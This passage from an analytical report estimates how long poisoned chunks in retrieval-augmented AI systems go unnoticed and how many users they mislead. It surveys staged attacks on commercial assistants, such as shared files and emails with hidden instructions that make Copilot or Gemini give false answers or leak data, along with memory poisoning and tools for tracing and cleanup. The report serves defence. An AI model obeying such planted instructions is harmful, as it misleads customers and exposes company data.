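$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.009} + \frac{1}{0.001}\right) \approx 556$$

and not 200. The hard-to-check page accounts for most of the total. If no user could know the right answer, as with an internal figure that appears nowhere else, $p$ could be close to zero and the page might stay until somebody audits it.

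The formula also overstates how much repeated questions from one person add to the chance of detection. Suppose each customer asks about the same refund four times and has a 0.5% chance of exposing the error, however often they ask. Exposing it then takes an average of 200 customers, or 800 affected interactions. This could matter more for an internal assistant, where a few employees may ask most of the questions on a topic.

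Biswas and Lin found that questioning is concentrated among some users. In conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned at least 70.6% of the answers, compared with 28.7% overall. Differences between conversations accounted for about a fifth of the variation in questioning. So a sceptical customer may challenge the assistant five times but make only one complaint.

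Staff responses to complaints can be linked in the same way. If the support team has decided that wrong refund limits are hallucinations, it will probably close the second and third complaints for the same reason as the first. But once one employee recognises the pattern, the old complaints may become useful.

People notice some errors only later, when a payment or a decision goes wrong. Suppose the planted page had given the limit as 60 days. A customer who believed it might return a jacket after 40 days and complain when the retailer refused the refund. Such a complaint is hard to ignore, so $p$ might be as high as 5%, and on average the 20th affected answer would lead to the first useful report. But if the complaint came 30 days after the answer, the assistant would have given another 540 wrong answers by then, for a total of about 560.

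The false 14-day limit, by contrast, persuades customers not to attempt a return, so the retailer never refuses one and no later event reveals the mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer who accepts the false limit would not bring a dispute like that.

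### Scheduled checks

A scheduled check doesn't depend on a customer noticing anything. Let $R$ be the time between checks and $c$ the chance that one check finds the poisoned chunk. If the chunk arrives at a random time, the next check is $R/2$ away on average. The average number of failed checks before a successful one is $1/c-1$, and each failure adds another $R$. The mean delay is therefore

$$\frac{R}{2} + R\left(\frac{1}{c}-1\right) = R\left(\frac{1}{c}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

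A weekly check with $c=0.8$ takes 5.25 days on average to find the error, and the retailer gives about 95 affected answers in that time. The table shows how both figures change with the interval between checks and the quality of the check, if nobody reports the error first.

| Interval | $c=0.8$ | $c=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.75 days, 14 affected | 4.5 days, 81 affected |
| Weekly | 5.25 days, 95 affected | 31.5 days, 567 affected |
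| Every 30 days | 22.5 days, 405 affected | 135 days, 2,430 affected |

On these assumptions, a daily check that finds only one poisoned chunk in five does slightly better than a weekly check that finds four in five.

One simple check is to ask the assistant about the refund limit and compare its answer with the official policy. If a test question behaves like a customer's, it exposes the planted page with probability $r \times s$, or 0.3. A single question each week would take almost 20 days on average, with about 357 affected customers. With five differently worded questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

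$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

if the five results are independent. The average delay then falls to 4.9 days and the count to about 88. Asking the five questions every day would reduce the count to about 13, though only for facts that the retailer has thought to test.

The formula also assumes that if one check misses a chunk, the next may still find it. This is reasonable if an employee reads a different random sample of pages each time, but an automatic scanner may give the same result every week. If the scanner can recognise 80% of poisoned chunks and never recognises the others, it finds the 80% after 3.5 days on average, and the other 20% stay until a user exposes them. Running it daily would find the 80% sooner but wouldn't help with the rest.

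When user reports with $p$ at 0.5% are combined with a weekly check with $c=0.8$, one or the other exposes the page after about 3.7 days on average, or 67 affected interactions. A customer report would come first about a third of the time, so the check matters more here. The reports still reduce the number of affected interactions by more than a quarter.

### When the count reaches hundreds

If detection depends only on users, the average number of affected interactions is in the hundreds when $p$ is between about 0.1% and 1%. Such values are plausible for a customer assistant, given the evidence on noticing and reporting, but no study here measured $p$ itself.

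Even at a $p$ of 0.5%, many incidents would be smaller than the average. The first useful report would come before the 100th affected interaction about 39% of the time, between the 100th and the 999th about 60% of the time, and at the 1,000th or later less than 1% of the time.

The count can also reach the hundreds when users are good at spotting the error, if complaints arrive late or staff respond slowly. At 18 affected interactions a day, the retailer's total passes 100 on the sixth day and stays below 1,000 for about eight weeks.

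The total should stay well below 100 if users know the subject and can easily report errors, or if a good check runs every day. It may also stay low if few people ask, since a chunk that affects one interaction a week would take almost two years to affect 100, and someone might replace the document before then. A service with 1,800 affected interactions a day would pass 100 in 80 minutes, probably before anyone had read the first complaint.

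## How long have such compromises gone unnoticed?

The retailer's average of 11 days comes from a formula, and there are hardly any real cases to check it against. A poisoned chunk's dwell time runs from when it becomes retrievable to when someone detects it, and measuring the harm also requires the number of users who got a changed answer. No published account of an incident in a production RAG system seems to include both dates and the number of users. The incident databases, vendor advisories and threat reports of 2025 and 2026 mostly cover staged attacks on commercial products, false claims planted on the web, and warnings from security companies.

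Many of the periods in these sources measure how long a flaw existed or how long it took to fix, rather than dwell time. Suppose the retailer's assistant has indexed wiki comments from strangers for two years when a researcher reports the flaw, and the retailer takes another month to fix it. The flaw lasted 25 months and the repair took one month. If an attacker planted the refund page 11 days before the fix, the dwell time was 11 days. If nobody planted anything, there was no dwell time.

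### Attacks staged on commercial products

In August 2024 the security company Zenity used a single document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's emails and files, give a false answer. Zenity Labs' *RAG Poisoning: All You Need is One Document* (2024) describes the test, in which an employee shares a Word file with a colleague. Copilot can use the file even if the colleague never accepts or opens it. When the colleague asks who the next chief executive of Microsoft is, Copilot gives the false name in the file.

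Zenity's researchers played both employees and asked the question to see the false answer, so the test did not measure how long such a compromise would go unnoticed. It involved one user and one question. The answer listed the file as its source, and a careful reader could have seen who wrote the file.

In another Zenity exercise that month, Copilot's answer contained fewer signs of the attack. PromptRiskDB's *Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider*, copied from a record in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an email aimed at users looking up bank details for a wire transfer. The email contained the attacker's details instead and manipulated the document reference in Copilot's answer.

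EchoLeak, a flaw in the same product, let an outside attacker use an email to make Copilot send them private data. The security startup Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had repaired the flaw by the time the story appeared on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said five months was a very long time for such a repair, and thought one reason was that this kind of flaw was new to Microsoft.

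The five months cover only the repair. The flaw existed before January, but nobody has established for how long. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers it very likely that organisations using Copilot were at risk until shortly before Aim published its findings.

Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. These claims deserve some weight because Microsoft can see far more of its own systems than an outsider can. But Microsoft didn't explain in its statement to Goldman how it checked, and the attack could make Copilot leave the malicious email out of its references, so a victim might have had nothing to report.

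Noma Security found a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Instructions hidden in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation could make the assistant leak company data. News of the fix came in December, in reports such as Paganini's (2025) *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. The repair therefore took at most about six months, and Google may have finished it well before the announcement.

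The oldest flaw in this group had been there for two years. It was in Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant, which has more than 43,000 users at the firm. The security firm Codewall had an AI agent attack Lilli, and within two hours the agent could read and change the production database. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the agent gained access to 3.68 million chunks, the assistant's entire knowledge base. McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it.

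An outside investigation found no evidence that Codewall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Because that finding concerns who read confidential information, it doesn't settle whether anyone altered a chunk. There is no sign that anyone did, but an altered chunk could have been retrievable for up to two years. Edward Kiledjian, an independent analyst, thinks Codewall overstated what it had demonstrated.

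| Case | Known age of the flaw | Time from report to fix | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, shared file | Not established | Not established | None, a staged test |
| Copilot, EchoLeak | At least about 5 months | About 5 months | None, according to Microsoft |
| Gemini Enterprise, GeminiJack | Not established | At most about 6 months | None reported |
| McKinsey's Lilli | About 2 years | Within a day | None found |

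Lists of incidents sometimes don't clearly separate tests from attacks. Habler and colleagues, whose hubness scanner was discussed earlier, list both Zenity's shared file and GeminiJack under "Real-World Attack Incidents", although they describe the first as a demonstration. In both cases, researchers carried out the attack on real products.

The OECD's incident monitor gives conflicting assessments of GeminiJack. One assessment in *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (OECD, 2025) classes the flaw as a hazard, because Noma discovered it and Google fixed it before any harm occurred. Another, based on a different news article, says the flaw caused direct harm. The repair took six months, and anyone taking durations from such records could easily mistake that period for the length of an attack.

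### False claims planted on the web

Many AI search tools fetch and summarise web pages, so they work like a RAG system with the web as its knowledge base. Web pages often have a publication date, which gives at least the start of the period in which a poisoned page went unnoticed.

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his website ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a contest he had invented. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

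It is harder to say when the claim stopped. Germain soon exposed his hoax in a BBC article. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, read it and published a rival false page that ranked her first, but an AI tool still named Germain as champion. He suspects his BBC article contributed to this result, because it repeated the claim while denying it. If he is right, a public correction can give a search tool another page that seems to support the false claim.

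Germain had also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary presented two of them as real. Science Quickly's *A tech journalist, some hot dogs and an AI hoax* (2026) dates the episode to 4 March, but we can't calculate how long that claim had lasted without the date of the hula-hooping page.

*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by late May, Google's spam policy explicitly covered attempts to manipulate AI answers. Google described this as a clarification of rules it already enforced. The change shows when Google publicly addressed the technique, but not when any particular claim was removed.

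Germain also found companies using the same technique for profit. In one case, AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. Cases like this are more relevant to dwell time than a journalist's hoax, because the company had no plan to reveal the deception, but Germain doesn't say when they began or ended.

The longest interval with usable dates comes from bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up. In early 2024 they began publishing blog posts and preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it. In April 2024, Copilot and Gemini described it as a real condition, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the answers were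 to questions about discoloured eyelids that didn't mention the disease.

The posts and preprints were all no longer online by 13 April 2026, when L'Indipendente published *Bixonimania la malattia inesistente che dimostra per l'ennesima volta i limiti*. At least some of the planted text may therefore have been available for about two years.

That is an upper limit, and the measurement is rather loose. The researchers knew from the start that the disease was false and deliberately left the texts online, and nobody tested whether the chatbots repeated the claim throughout that time. The chatbots may have learned the claim in training as well as from live searches. A model can repeat something from its training data after the original page has disappeared, whereas a RAG system cannot retrieve a chunk once every stored copy is gone.

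The case still shows how readers failed to notice. The team left obvious clues, including thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was made up. Even so, other scientists cited the preprints in a journal article. The newsletter aicentral reports that the journal retracted the article only after an inquiry from *Nature*, and that no earlier check had caught the fabrication. Anyone who read the paper could have spotted the hoax, which is not true of the planted refund page.

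There is also no reliable count of the people who received the false diagnosis. As aicentral points out, the 40 million claimed in a viral thread is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT gets each day, and has no specific connection to bixonimania.

### Memories that surface later

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones. A false statement that an attacker inserts into this memory may have no effect until the user asks about a related subject.

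In a 2026 demonstration by the security company Forcepoint, a travel assistant read a web page containing hidden text, saved a fake travel provider as a trusted one, and later recommended it. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports Forcepoint's warning that planted information could surface months later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example in which the user's flight is cancelled a month after the assistant reads the page.

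The month comes from the scenario, not from a measurement. How long a planted memory stays dormant depends mainly on how often the subject comes up. If a traveller needs urgent help twice a year, at random times, six months would pass on average before the assistant had any reason to retrieve the fake provider. Those six months count towards the dwell time but contain no affected interactions. The retailer's shared refund page would have almost no dormant period, because customers ask 200 refund questions a day.

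In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight expects some effects of the attack to become visible only after weeks or months. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that attackers are not yet using the technique widely and that most examples come from researchers, which he thinks gives organisations time to prepare.

However, ordinary businesses have already started trying it. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a company favourably. The companies hid many of them behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, so Kasabji can still be right about criminals.

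Microsoft's 60-day figure is the length of its search. The researchers counted attempts and didn't measure how many users clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or how long it lasted. They note that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Each click affects only the assistant's memory for the user who clicked, so the fan-out is usually small.

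It can also be hard to find out when such a case began. Microsoft's suggested searches for these links cover a week of records by default, and its tool can extend them to 30 days. If the user clicked a link three months ago, the false memory may still be active, but these searches can no longer find the record of the click.

### Dwell times of network intrusions

Investigators have measured how long ordinary computer break-ins go undetected, known as dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under false pretences.

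Mandiant's 14 days is close to the retailer's calculated average of 11 only by coincidence. Mandiant's figure is for network break-ins by people, and Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

A poisoned chunk could go undetected for longer than an intruder because it takes no actions of its own. An intruder has to log in, move between machines or copy files, and security software looks for those actions. Some intruders also reveal themselves by locking the victim's files and demanding money.

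On the other hand, customers can see the effect of a poisoned chunk, whereas an intruder can steal files without any customer noticing. The assistant tells 18 customers a day that the limit is 14 days, and if many of them know the real policy, the page could be removed much sooner than a typical intruder. We can't tell from Mandiant's data which effect would be stronger.

Intruders who want to stay hidden last 122 days, almost nine times as long as the 14-day median for all intruders, so a single median for all attacks would be misleading. A single median would probably be misleading for poisoned chunks too, since users can check some falsehoods much more easily than others.

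Mandiant also reports that some intruders using a tool called BRICKSTORM stayed in systems for nearly 400 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90. By the time these organisations discovered the intrusion, the evidence of how it began was gone. A RAG operator could have the same problem. If the retailer kept its retrieval logs for 90 days and found a poisoned page that had been there for 200, it could not count the affected answers from the first 110 days.

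### Cases that nobody records

Records include only the poisoned chunks that someone has found, so they can understate how long such chunks go unnoticed. Suppose attackers plant 100 pages on the same day, and the operators find 50 of them after 10 days but would need 1,000 days to find the rest. A survey after one year would include only the first 50 and give an average dwell time of 10 days, although the average for all 100 is 505 days.

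The same bias affects Mandiant's figures, because its investigators can only measure intrusions that somebody has discovered. It is probably worse for poisoned chunks, because when a customer believes a false answer, there are no stolen files or ransom note to reveal the attack.

Researchers' tests distort the record in the same direction, because the people who plant the text know where it is and want to report what happened. Noma told Google about GeminiJack on the day it found the flaw. Aim also contacted Microsoft after finding EchoLeak, although it waited for a complete fix before telling the public. A real attacker would tell nobody, so how quickly researchers report their own tests doesn't show how quickly a company would discover an attack.

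Some short cases are missing too. If an employee corrects the false refund limit on the first morning, the retailer has no reason to publish a report. Journalists are also more likely to write about a falsehood that lasted two years than one that lasted two hours. The missing long cases probably matter more, since a few of them can dominate an average, but nobody has data to show this.

### What can be said about a typical duration

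The evidence doesn't support even a rough range for how long a poisoned chunk typically goes undetected. Bixonimania suggests that a planted falsehood can stay available for about two years when few people read the source, but one deliberate test can't show how common that is. The lack of confirmed victims in the product cases also doesn't mean that real attacks are rare or short.

A dwell time of days to weeks is plausible for a shared assistant that gets a steady stream of questions, but that estimate still rests on the retailer calculation. A poisoned chunk on an obscure subject, or one that users can't check, could plausibly go undetected for months or years. Mandiant's 14 days is a good measurement of a different kind of attack, so an operator who needs a number for planning would do better to estimate it from its own traffic and complaints.

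## How are the chunk and the affected interactions found and cleaned up?

A customer writes to the retailer: "Your assistant said I had 14 days to return my shoes, but your website says 30." An employee opens the record of that conversation and reads the ten chunks the model received. Only one gives the limit as 14 days, so the planted page is easy to spot. The employee then has to remove it from the index, identify who else was misled and put things right with them.

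Reading the chunks takes longer when there are 50 of them, when several support the wrong answer, or when hundreds of complaints arrive. Researchers have built tools to automate the reading.

### Finding the responsible chunk

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a user's question and the reported wrong answer. It retrieves the top k chunks for the question again, and a language model judges whether each one promotes that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. RAGForensics removes the chunks that do and repeats the search, which brings up lower-ranked chunks, until the top k contains only chunks that the model has judged not to promote the answer.

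The researchers tested it on 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three benchmarks, with five planted texts per question. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones.

RAGForensics did much worse on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts in four such attacks on two benchmarks. They think instructions in those texts misled the judging model.

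The tool RAGOrigin relies less on one model's judgment. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and has the language model answer from five texts at a time. It continues down the ranking until at least half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer. This can reach planted texts that ranked just below the original top five and would move into it once staff removed the others.

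RAGOrigin then scores each text it has examined on three things:

- its similarity to the question;
- how well a second language model can predict the question from the text;
- how likely that model is to give the wrong answer after reading the text.

RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the texts into two clusters. It treats the cluster with the higher average as poisoned. Across nine attacks and five benchmarks, it wrongly flagged no more than 3% of clean texts and missed at most about 1% of poisoned ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

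The retailer's case could be harder, because its genuine policy closely resembles the planted page. Suppose RAGOrigin examines ten chunks: the two refund pages, which match the question equally well, and eight others that match it equally badly. Only the planted page makes the 14-day answer likely. On the common scale, where the average is 0, the scores would be:

| Chunk | Similarity | Predicts the question | Produces the wrong answer | Average |
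|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| Genuine policy | 2.00 | 2.00 | −0.33 | 1.22 |
| Each of the others | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.44 |

The genuine policy's average is closer to the planted page's than to the others', so the clustering groups the two refund pages and flags both. If staff deleted everything flagged, they would also delete the correct limit. RAGForensics might do better here because its judge checks only whether a chunk supports the 14-day answer.

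An attacker could also exploit either tool by filing a false complaint. If someone reported the correct 30-day answer as wrong, RAGForensics would probably flag the genuine policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in RAGOrigin and recommend that a person check the result.

### Finding the responsible sentence

If an attacker has changed one sentence in a long genuine page, deleting the whole chunk also removes correct information. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) try to find the exact words that caused the wrong answer. Their tool, RAGCharacter, needs a log of the full prompt. It hides part of that prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears.

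The method first hides the wrong answer in the highest-ranked chunk that contains it, which is often enough and takes one extra call to the model. If that fails, it tests up to five chunks, then up to five sentences in the most influential chunk, then up to 12 shorter passages. Finally, it keeps halving the best candidate to find the shortest influential text. It can repeat the whole search up to three times if the wrong answer persists.

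Cui and Liu measured how well the marked characters matched the planted ones with an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. RAGCharacter's average score over six language models was 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. At most 23% of the characters it marked had not been planted, compared with 76% to 98% for RAGForensics, which marks whole chunks.

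The search works best when the wrong answer repeats words from the chunk. One model, gpt-5-mini, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the poisoned questions, so there were few wrong answers to trace. The result applies only to the logged prompt. Once staff edit the page, the system has to index it again and may retrieve different chunks. Cui and Liu don't guarantee that the answer will then be correct.

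### Tracing starts with a complaint

All three tools begin after someone has reported a bad answer, so they can't shorten the wait for that report. In the earlier example, the first complaint would come at the 50th affected interaction on average.

Staff in that example traced only a quarter of the complaints to the planted page, which raised the average to 200. A trace costs a fraction of a cent, so the retailer could afford to trace every complaint. If that always exposed the page, the average would fall back to 50. Cutting the investigation from two days to two seconds would help less, sparing only 36 more customers.

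Tracing every complaint means handling many that have nothing to do with poisoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question without any retrieved text. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from the model. This test identified 97% of the errors that occurred without an attack. It is less reliable for a private fact such as the retailer's refund limit, because a model that doesn't know the limit might guess 14 days.

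RAGForensics describes another test, which is to remove the flagged chunks and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, something other than those chunks is responsible.

### Quarantining the page

The retailer should quarantine the planted page before deleting it. Quarantine stops the system from retrieving the page but lets staff keep its text, embedding and history for the investigation. They should quarantine every chunk from the same document, because overlapping chunks may repeat the false sentence.

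They also need to remove or block the page at its source, or the next sync may bring it back under a new identifier. An employee can then ask the customer's original question and a few rewordings of it to check that the assistant gives the 30-day limit.

### Listing the affected interactions

The retailer can find the other customers only if it kept the right records for each answer.

| Record | What it is for |
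|---|---|
| Customer, conversation and time | Contacting the people affected |
| Chunk identifier and version | Distinguishing the false text from earlier, correct text on the same page |
| Source document and author | Finding other chunks from the same source |
| Time of indexing | Setting the start of the search |
| Rank, and whether the chunk reached the prompt | Excluding chunks that a reranker dropped |
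| Full answer | Separating affected interactions from merely exposed ones |

If an attacker edited a genuine page, a search for the page's identifier alone would return months of correct answers as well as the false ones. A version number or a hash of the text identifies the answers that used the altered wording.

These records take up little space. At 200 bytes per retrieved chunk, logging ten chunks for each of 2,000 daily questions takes about 4 MB a day, plus the text of the answers. The retailer can store each version of a chunk once and refer to it by its hash.

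If the planted page appears in 120 refund answers a day for 11 days, the search returns 1,320 exposed interactions. Under the earlier assumptions, about 200 of those are affected. Searching the answers for "14 days" would find many of them, but would miss those where the assistant only said it was too late for a refund. Reading all 1,320 answers at one minute each would take 22 hours.

The retailer can then send each affected customer the correct limit. Some will have missed the real deadline because they believed the assistant, and the retailer could accept their returns late. It can't contact people who used the assistant without giving their details, though a notice on the refund page might reach a few.

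### Replaying old questions

If the retailer kept customers' questions but not the chunks retrieved for them, it can run the questions again on a restored copy of the old index. With the same embedding model and settings, this should show fairly accurately which questions retrieved the planted page. Running them on the cleaned index would miss every affected customer, because the page is no longer there.

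Using the current index with the planted page put back is less accurate, because documents added since then can take places in the results. These newer documents may not prevent staff from finding the planted page, though. In one test of RAGOrigin, the researchers added ten relevant texts for each question after the wrong answer but before the investigation, and the tool's accuracy barely changed.

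A replay can't recover what the assistant told each customer, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the provider may have updated the model since. In the example, about 396 exposed questions over the 11 days depended on the time limit, and half of them, 198, got a wrong answer.

In the worst case, the replayed answers are independent of the originals. The replay would then also produce 198 wrong answers, but only 99 would belong to customers who were misled, and it would miss the other 99 misled customers. The overlap should be larger in practice, because some questions are more likely than others to produce a wrong answer. Even so, it would be safer to notify all 396 customers.

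If the retailer didn't keep the questions either, it can only estimate how many users were affected from its traffic and the retrieval and adoption rates, and it wouldn't know which users to contact.

### Cached answers

Even after the planted page is removed, the false limit can remain in a semantic cache, which stores answers and reuses them for similar questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues explain in *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) that such a cache compares a new question's embedding with those of earlier questions. If one is similar enough, the cache returns the stored answer without sending the new question to the language model. Cloud platforms from Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba support semantic caching.

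The paper studies attackers who poison a cache by sending it questions, but a poisoned chunk can also poison the cache by accident. If the assistant tells the first customer that the limit is 14 days and the cache stores that answer, later customers can receive it even after the page is removed. A search of the retrieval logs may miss those conversations because the answer came from the cache. The log therefore also has to record which cached answer each customer received and which chunks produced it.

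Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, altered numbers in source documents and then repeated earlier questions. An ordinary semantic cache gave a wrong stored answer to 35% of all queries on one benchmark and 51.5% on another. The changes don't explain all of these errors, because on the first benchmark the cache also gave wrong answers to 15.5% of queries when the documents hadn't changed.

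Shah's alternative reuses an answer only if it passes four checks:

- the new question is similar to the old one;
- the two questions retrieve mostly the same chunks;
- the chunks they share have the same version;
- most of the answer's words appear in the newly retrieved text.

The share of queries that received a wrong stored answer fell to 0% on the first benchmark and 1.5% on the second, in large part because the cache was hardly used. The share of queries answered from the cache fell from 62% to 0.5% on the first benchmark and from 56.5% to 2% on the second.

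The checks, as Shah defines them, might also miss a deleted page. Suppose the new top 10 matches the old one except that another chunk has replaced the planted page. The two lists share 9 of 11 distinct chunks, an overlap of 82%, which could be enough to pass. The version check compares only chunks that appear in both lists, so it skips the planted page. The word check skips words of fewer than three characters, including "14".

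A record of which answers depend on which documents avoids this problem. *FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record and discards every dependent answer when a document changes. In a test with 208 requests about company filings, the system still answered 53% from its cache, and none of its outputs relied on outdated sources. Four versions without this safeguard each produced 46 outdated outputs (22%). Financial questions may be unusually easy to match safely to cached answers, because each one names a company and a reporting period.

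If the retailer has no such list, it could delete only the cached answers that are close in meaning to "refunds". *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) describes this approach but notes that the similarity cut-off is hard to choose in advance. With only 2,000 questions a day, the retailer could instead empty the whole cache and pay for some extra model calls while it refills.

Some systems save time by storing a model's internal calculations for each document. *Contiguity, Not Importance* (2026) points out that these go out of date when the document changes, so staff need to clear them as well.

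### Memories, summaries and copies

An assistant with long-term memory may have saved the false limit as a note about a customer's return. In *Forget the Lineage* (November 2026), a memory system wrote 967 notes from 2,795 turns of conversation. The model can use old notes when it writes new ones, so an error in one can spread to others. The paper also found that the memory product mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

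Deleting the original record does little if a summary repeats it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that information in summaries was about as recoverable after this kind of deletion as after none. In its tests, rewriting the summary from clean records, deleting it, or replacing it with a redaction marker each solved the problem. Staff first have to know which summaries used the record. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested deletion with complete information about those links, and describes the result as an upper limit on what such deletion can achieve.

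In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting a known false memory and running the search again corrected more than 90% of the poisoned answers. Removing false memories without losing useful ones is harder. *MemSecBench* (2026) found that repairs removed the poison in 86.3% of cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in about 56% of cases.

Sometimes deletion isn't enough because the assistant has already acted on the error. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case in which deleting three poisoned memories didn't correct the final answer. The agent also had to repeat the steps that had relied on them.

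False answers can also return to the knowledge base as new documents. The retailer indexes old support tickets, so a ticket that quotes the assistant's 14-day answer becomes another poisoned chunk. If every affected conversation became a ticket, there would be about 200 after 11 days, enough to fill a top-10 list. Deleting the original page would then leave many chunks with the same false limit, each with its own identifier and a trusted source.

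Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in company knowledge bases. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on agent memory, which show that a system can reuse text it generated. The retailer could reduce the risk by marking text written by the assistant and keeping it out of the index. To clean up, staff would have to search for the false claim as well as the planted page's identifier.

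Copies outside the system are harder to find. An employee may have pasted the 14-day limit into a training guide, or a customer may have posted it on a forum. The retailer can search its own documents, but it depends on people who receive the correction to update other copies. If the retailer misses the copy in the training guide and the assistant indexes that guide, the assistant could start repeating the 14-day limit again.

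### Reducing the fan-out beforehand

The retailer could hold new documents for review before indexing them. tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* recommends sorting sources into verified internal documents, user contributions, and material from other websites. User contributions would wait in a staging area for automatic checks, and a person would read only those that were flagged. The article reports no measurements of how well this works. Its suggested checks look mainly for hidden instructions and odd formatting, and the planted page has neither.

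Having people review every ticket and new page would catch more, but it takes time. If the retailer received 150 tickets and 10 new pages a day, reading each for two minutes would take over five hours. Reading only the pages would take 20 minutes but leave the tickets unchecked.

Review also delays correct information. If the retailer extended its refund limit to 45 days and the new page waited two days for approval, 120 customers would ask about the limit during that time, and many could get the old answer. The hub scans described earlier could help choose which documents to hold for review, but they would often select important policy pages.

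A second measure is to restrict which sources the system may use for each topic. If it answered refund questions only from the policy team's pages, a planted wiki comment could not affect those answers. But the system would first have to recognise a refund question, and it might not recognise the one about the jacket that doesn't fit. The restriction would also exclude useful details from old tickets, such as how staff handled a damaged item. It would not stop an attacker who edited an official page.

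Fixed test questions are more promising for facts that the retailer can list in advance. If it asked the five refund questions from the scheduled-check example after every update, before customers could use the new index, it would detect the planted page about 83% of the time. If the page would otherwise mislead 200 customers on average, the tests would reduce that average to about 34.

tianpan.co suggests comparing the meaning of new answers with that of stored ones. For refund limits, the retailer should compare the numbers directly, since the two answers would have nearly the same embedding. Testing 100 facts with five questions each would add 500 questions per update, a quarter of a normal day's traffic. Staff would also have to approve each real policy change that made a test fail.

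Finally, the retailer could release new chunks gradually. If only 5% of conversations could retrieve the planted page during its first week, it would affect about 6 customers in that week instead of 126. But if the retailer relied on complaints alone, the page would still mislead 200 customers on average, spread over more than seven months.

Gradual release is therefore useful only if staff check the new chunks during the trial. There seem to be no published tests of it for RAG systems. It also delays new information, which 95% of conversations would go without for a week. The retailer could exempt the policy team's pages so that real changes reached everyone at once, but then an attacker's edit to one of those pages would skip the trial too.
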